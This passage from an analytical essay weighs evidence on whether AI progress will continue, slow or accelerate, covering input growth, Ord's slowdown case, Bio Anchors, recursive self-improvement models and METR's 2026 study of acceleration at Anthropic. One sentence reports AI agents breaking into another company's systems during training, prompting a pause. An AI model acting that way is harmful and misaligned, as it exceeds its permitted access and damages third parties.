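If we date the trend from 2024, the default is therefore to doubt that the pace will last until AI can do a thousand years of work, and anyone confident that it will last needs an argument. These are the chances that the pace lasts until AI reaches each level. AI could still reach a level later at a slower pace.

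The same standard applies to everyone who departs from the default. Lindy's law alone doesn't justify being 95% sure that the recent pace will hold for two more years, or that it won't. Forecasters who expect acceleration are also predicting a change in the trend. The AI Futures Project accepts that it has to justify this prediction, and offers a detailed model of how AI would speed up research. The model may or may not be right, but Alexander can't defend the project's forecast by appealing to the default.

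"Burden of proof" fits forecasting poorly. In a trial, the side with the burden loses if it fails to prove its case. But even a weak argument for a plateau should raise the probability of one a little, and failing to prove that a plateau is coming doesn't show that growth will continue.

### Following the trend or reasoning about its causes

In an online forum exchange about how far an argument about causes should move someone away from the default, one participant defended placing some weight on extending the curve. She argued that people who identify a bottleneck are often right that one source of progress is running out, but that something new then takes its place and the overall trend continues. Obstacles are usually easier to see in advance than the ways around them, so people who reason from known causes tend to overestimate the obstacles.

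Critics replied that even if progress is a series of S-curves, we don't know how long the flat stretches between them will last, so the replacement may not arrive on time. One critic pointed to the "AI winters", periods in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s when funding and enthusiasm for AI collapsed. A defender answered that these winters are hard to see on a graph of computer chess performance, so progress may have continued even while the field was out of fashion.

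Another participant asked which kinds of trend the "curve keeps going up" heuristic had worked for. Anyone who used it in 2009 to forecast Spain's economy over the next ten years would have done badly. The costs that Farmer and Lafond studied are probably the best answer so far, and they support extending a trend for several years with wide margins of error, but not confidence that a particular rate will hold for decades.

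The defender's point still means that people who predict a plateau from a shortage, of training data for example, have to argue both that the shortage will slow AI companies down and that the companies won't find a substitute in time. If people who expect growth to continue accept that one source of progress is running out, they should be able to name plausible replacements and estimate how soon each could make a difference.

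## Asking whether the causes of progress can keep growing

Forecasters judge whether a shortage of money, chips or data will slow AI progress by estimating how fast each input to that progress is growing and asking what might stop it from growing.

### How the inputs combine

Effective compute rises when algorithms become more efficient as well as when companies buy more chips. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, multiply three yearly growth factors:

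2.5 (spending on hardware) × 1.5 (computing power per dollar) × 3 (algorithmic efficiency) = 11.25.

They round this down to tenfold growth a year because every factor is uncertain. They also cite an estimate of sixfold algorithmic gains a year, which would double the total.

On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 38% of the growth in effective compute, cheaper computing for 17% and better algorithms for 45%. Suppose the time horizon doubles each time effective compute grows by some fixed factor. If spending stopped growing and nothing else changed, a four-month doubling time would lengthen to about 6.4 months. Genewein and colleagues warn that nobody knows whether capabilities will keep tracking effective compute this way.

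The table gives recent growth rates and the nearest known limits. The spending figure comes from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), which tracks the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The rates for cash, chips, power and training runs come from Epoch AI, and the memory limit comes from a 2026 Federal Reserve note.

| Input | Recent growth | Nearest known limit |
|---|---|---|
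| Capital spending by the four companies | 1.84 times in the year to the third quarter of 2026 | Cash from operations, growing about 1.23 times a year at these companies and Oracle |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5 times a year since 2024 | Supply of high-bandwidth memory |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3 times a year since mid-2024 | Time needed to build and equip sites |
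| Computing power of the largest training runs | 5 times a year since 2020 | Total supply of AI chips |
| Algorithmic efficiency | About 3 times a year | None known |
| Training data | No comparable figure | Stock of high-quality human writing |

### Which limit comes first

The companies are already reaching the limit on cash. In June 2026, Epoch AI extended recent trends and found that capital spending at the five largest buyers would exceed their operating cash around the third quarter. It projected that Alphabet, Google's parent company, would reach that point in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of 2027. According to Fitzgerald, both had negative free cash flow (operating cash minus capital spending) by the third quarter of 2026, as did Amazon. Part of Alphabet's shortfall came from a European fine and a bill for inventory, so the projection may not have been as far off as it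 looks.

A company that runs out of spare cash can keep building by borrowing, selling shares or drawing on its savings, and Epoch AI notes that all five buyers remain profitable. An August study of Anthropic's expansion, listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But further growth now depends more on what lenders and shareholders will accept.

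For now, some companies are short of equipment rather than customers. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Another bottleneck is the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need to get data quickly enough, most of which is made by two Korean firms, Samsung and SK Hynix. The Federal Reserve note describes memory as an emerging binding constraint as models get larger.

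Growth in chip supply has slowed since the first rush of buying after ChatGPT. According to Epoch AI, the computing power added each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Newer chips can also do more than their raw computing power suggests. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

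Two of the growth rates in the table also conflict. The largest training runs have been growing twice as fast as the supply of chips, and this can continue only while a few companies take a rising share of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of it in 2025. If their use grows fivefold a year while the total grows 2.5-fold, their share doubles every year. Starting from 25%, they would need half of the total in 2026 and all of it in 2027.

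Fivefold growth is a plausible assumption for these companies. Epoch AI estimates that spending on computing is rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power as it did a year earlier. These companies can't take every chip, because Google, Meta and many others want them too. Unless chip production speeds up, training runs should therefore keep growing, but their growth should start slowing towards 2.5-fold a year by about 2027.

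### How long spending can grow at its present rate

Another way to look for a limit is to calculate when spending would become implausibly large compared with a whole economy. The following calculation uses the United States and makes four assumptions:

- The four companies spent $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $840 billion a year.
- Their spending keeps growing by 84% a year.
- US output is $33.01 trillion a year, the figure in JEC Republicans' *Q3 2026, Advance Estimate* (2026), from the Republican staff of Congress's Joint Economic Committee.
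- Output grows by 6% a year before adjusting for inflation. It grew by 5.9% over the past year, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put the latest quarter's annual rate at 6.2%.

Spending now equals 2.54% of US output, and this ratio grows by a factor of 1.84/1.06 each year. The time until it reaches 10% is

t = ln(10 / 2.54) / ln(1.84 / 1.06) ≈ 1.37 / 0.55 ≈ 2.5 years,

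or early 2029. The next table shows how the answer changes with the growth rate and the threshold. Epoch AI's longer trend, which starts in 2023 and includes Oracle, is about 70% a year.

| Yearly growth in spending | Years until 5% of US output | Years until 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 40% | 2.4 | 4.9 |

The calculation includes the companies' spending outside the United States and on things besides AI equipment, so it shows how large their spending is relative to the US economy, not what share of the economy goes to AI. Epoch AI's narrower estimate, which counts only computing infrastructure built in the United States, was 1.4% of US output in early 2026. At the same growth rates, it would reach 10% in autumn 2029.

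The 10% level is not a physical limit, and investors could lose patience much sooner. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows that analysts expect the largest buyers to spend about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and roughly the same each year until 2030. That would keep spending near 3% of US output. Analysts may be too cautious, since the four companies raised their own plans for 2026 from about $640 billion in January to at least $720 billion in July. A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, predicts that training compute will keep growing fairly quickly until 2029–2031, and after that not much faster than computing gets cheaper.

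In these forecasts, rapid growth in spending ends between 2027 and the early 2030s. For AI to keep improving at the present rate after that, something else would have to grow faster, most likely algorithmic efficiency. But researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so algorithmic progress might slow along with spending.

### Ord's case for a slowdown from 2027

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks companies are using up gains they can make only once. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, he predicts "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026".

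His argument starts with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Ord told 80,000 Hours that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much computing power. In symbols, with C for computing power,

error ∝ C^(−0.05),

because a million raised to the power −0.05 is about one half. Companies have already paid for one such halving. At fivefold growth a year, the next would take 8.6 years.

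Companies have found two other ways to use computing power. The first is reinforcement learning, which used so little at first that they could increase it very quickly. When Ord wrote, he thought they could increase it about tenfold before it used as much computing power as pre-training, and then perhaps tenfold again. After that, it can grow only as fast as the whole training budget.

The second is inference scaling, which means letting a model compute for longer on each question. Training is a one-off cost, but the company pays for this extra computing every time someone uses the model. Ord expects these costs to rise very steeply, and a benchmark that doesn't measure cost won't show the increase. He also shares Epoch AI's concern that progress may be slower on tasks whose answers a computer can't check.

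Ord says scaling may become about half as important as it was, but he doesn't predict a plateau, and he specifically denies that this means progress will be half as fast. He also allows that a new way to use computing power might be found.

The forum post *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* replies that AI would keep improving quickly even if nobody found a new way to scale and investment stopped rising as a share of the economy. Algorithms improve about threefold a year and hardware about 1.4-fold. Together they increase effective compute about 4.2-fold a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years.

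Falling costs also weaken his point about inference. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, so a method that is a hundred times too expensive today would be affordable in a little over three years. His scaling law is also less discouraging than it sounds. AI became far more useful while companies were paying for the first halving of error, so a small reduction in error can evidently make a large practical difference.

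Even if all these replies are right, they support continued growth at a slower rate, which is close to what Ord predicts. Tenfold growth every 1.6 years is only about 60% of the recent pace on a logarithmic scale. The evidence from 2026 barely tests his forecast. He expected a little slowing this year, and METR's reported doubling time of 3.6 months shows none. But he had also said METR's time horizons might keep rising because companies were spending more on inference. A better test would be to measure, in late 2027, how much more models can do for the same cost per task.

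### The case for continued scaling until 2030

Epoch AI has twice checked whether physical limits would stop scaling this decade. Its 2024 study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year, which would make it about 4,000 times larger after six years. The study considered limits from electricity, chip manufacturing, the supply of data, and a "latency wall". The latency wall exists because the steps of a training run have to happen one after another and each takes some minimum time, so only a certain number fit into a few months, however many chips a company buys.

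Epoch AI returned to the question in *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned. The report works out how much computing power, electricity and data the current trend would need by 2030. According to Epoch AI's *Impact report 2025*, the researchers judged that each potential bottleneck could probably be overcome. They expected uneven benefits, with digital research advancing much more than physical research. Any drug that regulators approve by 2030, for example, is already in development.

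One weakness in this argument is that it considers each bottleneck separately, when a trend can continue only if companies overcome all of them. If there were five independent bottlenecks and companies had an 85% chance of overcoming each, they would have only a 44% chance (0.85⁵) of overcoming all five. The true figure is probably higher because the bottlenecks aren't independent. Enough money can buy power stations, memory factories and data all at once. But the trend then depends on spending, and companies may not pay for everything they could build. Chip supply is already growing more slowly than the fourfold rate in the 2024 study.

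People who expect growth to continue also point out that AI companies have replaced exhausted methods before. When pre-training became expensive, they turned to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Genewein and colleagues say models may get past the apparent limit set by the supply of human writing fairly smoothly, by learning from data they generate themselves through trial and error in simulations and the real world.

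Some readers of Astral Codex Ten argued in the comments that AI companies are content to scale up what works, and would assign far more researchers to finding new methods if scaling stopped working. Another reader answered that the companies are already trying every approach they can, so there may be fewer untried ideas than this argument suggests. Some abilities, such as learning continuously on the job, might need a new kind of model rather than more training of the current kind.

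The record of replacements is encouraging but short. There have been only a couple of major changes since GPT-2, and the next one could still take years.

### Why the Bio Anchors forecast was so late

Forecasts based on causes can go badly wrong even when most of their assumptions are good. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra published *Biological Anchors*, the most influential AI forecast of its time. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AGI, using five reference points, or anchors, such as the computing capacity of the human brain. She then estimated how quickly effective compute was growing and calculated when it would reach the required amount:

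years = log(compute needed / compute available) / log(yearly growth factor).

The median date was around 2053. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander says her premises held up very well. Progress since 2020 has come from larger data centres, and she was close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper. He still thinks the date was about twenty years too late.

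Most of the error comes from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, while Epoch AI later estimated 200%, or threefold growth. She also didn't account for companies training their models for longer. As a rough calculation, if physical computing power grows 3.6-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's figures, effective compute grows 4.7-fold a year with 30% algorithmic progress and 10.8-fold with 200%. Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone shortens a 33-year wait to about 21 years and moves the date from 2053 to 2041.

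Cotra warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Her main source was a study of how much computing power it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. The requirement had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed the requirement would fall more slowly for an AGI, because researchers couldn't aim directly at an AGI as they could at a narrow benchmark, and because an AGI might require solving several separate problems.

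Both reasons were sensible, but progress turned out to be faster than they suggested. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the available gains. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task. In 2020, Cotra could list reasons to expect slower progress, but researchers had not yet discovered the reason to expect faster progress. Forecasters face the same problem with shortages, since they can measure the supply of memory chips but not the effect of a method that nobody has invented.

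Alexander judges Cotra's date too late by comparing it with what most forecasters now expect, not with the actual arrival of AGI. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still expects AGI in 2050, and if that is right, *Biological Anchors* did not put the date too late. Its error about algorithmic progress is more certain, because researchers have measured that progress.

An overlooked cause can slow progress as well as speed it up, so this mistake isn't a reason to move every causal forecast earlier. Forecasters should show how much their date changes when each input changes, and spend the most time on the inputs that affect it most. Cotra's model was clear enough for others to find the mistake, which is an advantage over a forecast based on intuition.

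### When companies slow down on purpose

Most forecasts based on inputs leave out the possibility that companies will deliberately hold back. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced pauses in training for reasons other than their methods no longer working. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic said the same month that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training its most capable models to use tools.

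On a chart, a pause can still look like a technical limit. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months, but progress stops for two months of the year. The horizon grows 5.7-fold that year instead of eightfold, and the measured doubling time rises to 4.8 months. Someone who fits a curve to that year alone could mistake the pause for the start of a plateau. Withholding a finished model has a similar effect on public data, even if the company keeps improving its models internally.

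Forecasters can distinguish a pause from a limit by plotting capability against effective compute instead of time. During a pause, effective compute in new models stops rising, so the next point on the plot comes later but should still fall on the old line. If the technology were approaching a limit, each tenfold increase in effective compute would bring a smaller improvement. Outsiders would find this hard to check, because companies rarely publish how much computing power they use.

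Short pauses also can't explain much of a slowdown. At the recent pace, a two-week halt would reduce progress by about 0.12 doublings, well below the noise in METR's measurements. If the doubling time rises to eight months in 2027, a forecaster who expected fast growth would need to point to a much longer interruption to explain it.

Longer interruptions are possible. If more capable agents cause more serious accidents, companies may have to pause more often as their models improve, and progress could stall even without a technical limit. Investors would probably notice the pauses. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027 unless there is serious "pacing" of the AI market. If spending continues through a pause, new chips will keep arriving, and the first model trained afterwards may make up some of the lost progress.

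## Testing whether AI is speeding up its own development

Algorithmic efficiency is the only main input to AI progress with no known limit, and AI systems now do some of the work of improving it. If better AI finds algorithms that produce still better AI, progress could accelerate even if companies stopped buying more chips and hiring more researchers. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 trying to determine whether this acceleration had begun.

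### How the feedback loop works

People call this process recursive self-improvement, or RSI, but some mean any use of AI in AI research and others mean only research with no humans involved. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) avoids the term and instead examines when progress would become a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning it would keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and chips.

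In their basic model, more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms, and better algorithms make the next AI more capable. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around the loop gives its overall strength, here called G:

G = (return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability).

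The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises after a lasting 1% increase in research effort. It is lower when good ideas are getting harder to find. With fixed inputs, the growth rate keeps rising if G is above 1, and progress gradually slows if G is below 1.

A loop with G below 1 can still speed up research a lot. Suppose G is 0.5 and a company hires enough extra staff to raise algorithmic efficiency by 1%. The better AI adds another 0.5%, that improvement adds 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. The loop doubles the effect of the hiring, but it can't keep progress accelerating on its own. So even if AI has doubled the pace of research at a company, the acceleration isn't necessarily self-sustaining.

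### How strong the loop is

To estimate G, Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e raised to the power of a model's ECI score. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, which puts the return to research at ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. A model gains about 6.5 ECI points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). For G to exceed 1, each extra ECI point must therefore raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

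The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when studies had not yet established that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain in productivity from AI. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point, which makes G about 0.56.

This estimate depends heavily on uncertain numbers. The table recalculates G with other figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

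| Productivity gain over 16 ECI points | G if algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold a year | G if it grows 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

With the most favourable figures, the loop would already sustain itself. But Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gain. Faster engineers also don't speed up every part of research. If staff account for a third of research inputs, a fourfold gain multiplies research effort by only 4^(1/3) ≈ 1.6. With threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency, G then falls to about 0.19.

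Other estimates differ just as widely. In September, Naam calculated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which corresponds to a G of 0.1 to 0.2. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) found a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. In his model, AI has to become capable of a larger share of research tasks, and companies have to get more AI work out of the same chips. Rapid progress on one can't make up for slow progress on the other. He thinks capability is probably improving fast enough, but efficiency is borderline.

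All these estimates rely on past data, and G has probably been rising. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 ECI points could therefore understate how much the latest models help.

### Why hyperbolic growth can still reach a ceiling

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that many models of the loop use,

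dA/dt = kA^r,

where A measures AI's ability or efficiency. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic and A becomes infinite at a finite date. For example, when r is 2 the solution is

A(t) = A₀ / (1 − kA₀t),

which becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(kA₀).

Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. The equation also treats improvement as continuous, whereas a company has to design and train each new AI before it can help to build the next. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. However large the improvement in each generation, A can become infinite in a finite time only if infinitely many generations fit into that time, which requires the generation time to shrink towards zero.

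He takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which the researchers are AIs running on computers that double in speed after two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if building faster computers always takes at least three months, the doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 3 months, and after four years the computers are 32 times as fast. From then on their speed doubles every three months, which is ordinary exponential growth.

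Growth can also slow because A itself approaches a limit. Adding a damping term to the hyperbolic equation gives, for example,

dA/dt = kA²(1 − A/K),

where K is the ceiling. While A is small, this is almost the same as a pure hyperbola. The percentage growth rate, kA(1 − A/K), rises until A reaches half of K, then falls towards zero. Growth is therefore fastest, in percentage terms, just when A has only one doubling left. Until then, someone tracking the growth rate would see only acceleration.

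Possible ceilings include the physical limits of silicon chips, the limits of neural networks, and a lack of training data for some skills. Nobody knows how far above today's AI these ceilings are. Ord finds it plausible that growth would accelerate from today's exponential to a much faster one, and then level off.

Even if a hyperbola fit METR's data best, that wouldn't show that AI was about to become superintelligent. An infinite time horizon would mean only that AI never fails at the kinds of task METR uses, however long they are. Such an AI could still learn slowly or lack creativity.

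### What METR found at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its report on 5 November. According to the extracts Zvi quotes, Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff.

Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the statistical interval, presumably because METR also allowed for doubts about the index and the baseline.

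METR thinks AI now causes most of the acceleration and put its share at about 80%, but called the number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mainly assists human researchers, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would therefore be speeding up progress by a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7, which matches the factor Lifland and colleagues took from the report.

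In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the speed had doubled (Benzinga, 2026). METR saw a private version of that assessment and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Shortly before METR published, Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that, to meet this definition, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation must be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. This is less certain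 than METR's central estimate suggests, because the policy requires a comparison with the fastest earlier rate, and METR's baseline may have been unusually slow.

### Whether computing power could explain it

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute was already growing quickly before October 2025. Steady growth tends to produce a steady rise in the index, so compute would have had to start growing faster to explain the acceleration.

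A rough calculation from public figures supports METR. If the index normally rises by 14 points a year, progress at 1.9 times that rate adds another 12.6 points. If each e-fold increase in effective compute adds 6.5 points, those extra points require effective compute to grow by a further factor of e^(12.6/6.5), or about 7, every year. To provide that, training compute would have had to grow about 35-fold a year instead of fivefold. Anthropic could hardly have bought that much, since its spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year.

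The same calculation raises a doubt about the result. If better algorithms supplied the whole gain, their efficiency would have had to grow about 21-fold a year instead of threefold. Anthropic may have made extraordinary progress on algorithms, or part of the rise in AECI may come from training on the kinds of tasks the index includes. The calculation also assumes that AECI behaves like Epoch AI's index, and this may be only roughly true.

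METR's conclusion about training compute doesn't cover the compute used for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A company could therefore speed up its research by running more experiments, without training its models on more compute. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by a writer who works at OpenAI, reports that some critics of the report observed that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. That matters for METR's conclusion only if the growth in spending has sped up and much of the money goes to experiments.

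METR also saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would hold back progress significantly in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more information.

Its caution makes sense, because a bottleneck can stay hidden until AI has sped up everything around it. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case where total computing use is the sum of what two necessary processes use. Suppose each uses one unit and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total falls from 2 units to 1.1, so overall efficiency rises by a factor of 1.8. Even if that process used no computing, overall efficiency would only double. Research at Anthropic could similarly speed up and then stall once the parts that AI can't improve make up most of the work.

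### Weaknesses in the evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said revealing exactly what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster, and that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

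Zvi thinks METR is implying that it has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That may be true, but much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to a German translation of the report's opening in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR's staff also disagreed, though most of those on the project came to accept a roughly twofold speed-up.

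The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, because AECI consists largely of tasks that are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues explain how the loop could speed up narrow abilities, such as optimising algorithms, without speeding up the broader abilities that matter to most of the economy. The error could also be in the other direction, since METR found signs that AECI has sometimes understated the growth in AI's practical effects.

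METR's slow baseline may exaggerate Anthropic's acceleration. If Anthropic's normal pace before October 2025 was 25% higher than the measured pace, the acceleration falls from 1.9 times to about 1.5 times. One possible reason for the slow baseline is that more than half of the baseline period came before Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025. Part of the acceleration could therefore be a delayed effect of the faster progress that Epoch AI found in reasoning models.

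Staff surveys add little evidence. In informal polls, people using Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers, and because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and broad questions.

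Even if the answers were accurate, they would be compatible with METR's estimate. If staff again make up a third of research inputs, a 12-fold gain would multiply research effort by 12^(1/3), or about 2.3.

Counting code has similar problems. Anthropic says its engineers ship eight times as much code as they did in 2021–2025. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates from a similar figure that coding agents more than double a researcher's output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If AI writes longer code to do the same job, the gain is smaller. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

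The result also depends on models that outsiders can't test. METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. Zvi says someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and that the pace hasn't otherwise changed. A jump and a lasting acceleration are hard to tell apart at first, because both make a line through the recent points steeper. The documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR said its own figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

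Those models make a single jump less likely, but they could also distort the comparison unless all models are dated the same way. If recent models are dated from the end of training and older ones from their public release, the recent ones get a head start. With a head start of three months, a year at the old pace would look like 15 months of progress, or an acceleration of 1.25 times.

### Whether OpenAI's data contradict METR's report

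The small increase that OpenAI reported on 18 November 2026 seems to conflict with METR's estimate for Anthropic. The rate of 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's version of the ECI is only 17% above Epoch AI's 14, whereas METR's estimate is 90% above its baseline.

Both results could be true, because they describe different companies. But they are hard to reconcile with the claim that today's AI makes research 1.7 times as fast wherever people use it heavily. OpenAI also uses it heavily, and said in July that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI made OpenAI's research 1.7 times as fast, its research without AI would be moving at only 1.17/1.7, or 69%, of the earlier pace. Diminishing returns could explain such a fall, but a simpler explanation is that AI has sped up research less at OpenAI.

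The gap is probably due in part to different baselines. Epoch AI's rate since late 2024 mostly covers the period after reasoning models had raised the pace, while METR's baseline for Anthropic starts in March 2024. The same current pace looks like a smaller acceleration when compared with a faster baseline.

Anthropic may also have been catching up with other companies. Naam says in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that this explains much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public record. A company that starts behind can improve faster for a while because copying methods that already work elsewhere is usually easier than discovering new ones.

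Catching up probably can't explain the whole difference. At 1.9 times 14 points a year, Anthropic would have gained 26.6 points, about ten more than OpenAI. The two companies' public models had equal ECI scores in November 2026, so Anthropic's would have had to be about ten points behind a year earlier. That seems unlikely, since Claude Opus 4.5 had one of the longest time horizons of any model in November 2025. Anthropic's unreleased models may be well ahead of its public ones, or the companies' indexes may not be comparable.

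### Rising inputs and AI assistance can overlap

According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and their analysis leaves open how much of the gain came from AI.

This doesn't contradict METR's finding on training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff, experiments and AI agents. But more researchers or experiments would speed up progress even without AI assistance, so if they explain most of the acceleration, METR's 80% estimate is too high.

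Spending on AI agents is different, because it is both a rising input and a way for AI to speed up research. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, research effort grows at the average growth rate of its inputs, weighted by their share of spending. Suppose a company's use of agents grows 100-fold in a year, everything else triples, and agents account for 20% of spending. Then

growth in research effort = e^(0.8 × ln 3 + 0.2 × ln 100) ≈ 6 times,

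instead of 3 times. An economist could correctly attribute the extra growth to a rising input, and METR could correctly attribute it to AI.

Stronger models can also speed up AI development by bringing in more revenue, which the company can spend on chips and staff to build the next model. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate, economic feedback loop. Part of the growth in ordinary inputs may therefore come from earlier AI progress, even though AI didn't do any of the additional research.

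### Data that would settle the disagreement

A breakdown of Anthropic's research budget before and after October 2025 could help test Imas and Garicano's explanation against METR's. AI is the more likely cause if spending on agents jumped while staff and experiments grew at their old rates, but it contributed less if those other inputs sped up as well. Cunningham and colleagues include such breakdowns in a list of figures companies could publish, along with the growth of algorithmic efficiency and the share of technical advances that AI produces.

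A controlled experiment would be more convincing. A company could randomly assign some teams extra AI labour or extra compute for experiments, then compare their progress with that of other teams. As a cheaper alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

To compare Anthropic with OpenAI, an outside organisation would have to score both companies' internal models on the same index, using the same dates and baseline period. As Anthropic releases models as strong as the ones METR saw, those public models will provide a weaker test.

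The next year of data should also help. If Anthropic was mostly catching up, its progress should fall back towards 14 to 16 points a year. If AI assistance has raised the pace but G is still below 1, progress could stay near 27 points a year while the inputs keep growing. If G is above 1, the pace should keep rising even if the inputs don't grow any faster.

Even a further rise wouldn't show how long the acceleration could last. Ord points out that no finite stretch of data can show whether growth will eventually explode. He suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning. If those times stopped shrinking while each generation brought the same percentage improvement, growth would settle into a steady exponential rate, faster than before.

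## Checking benchmark trends against real work

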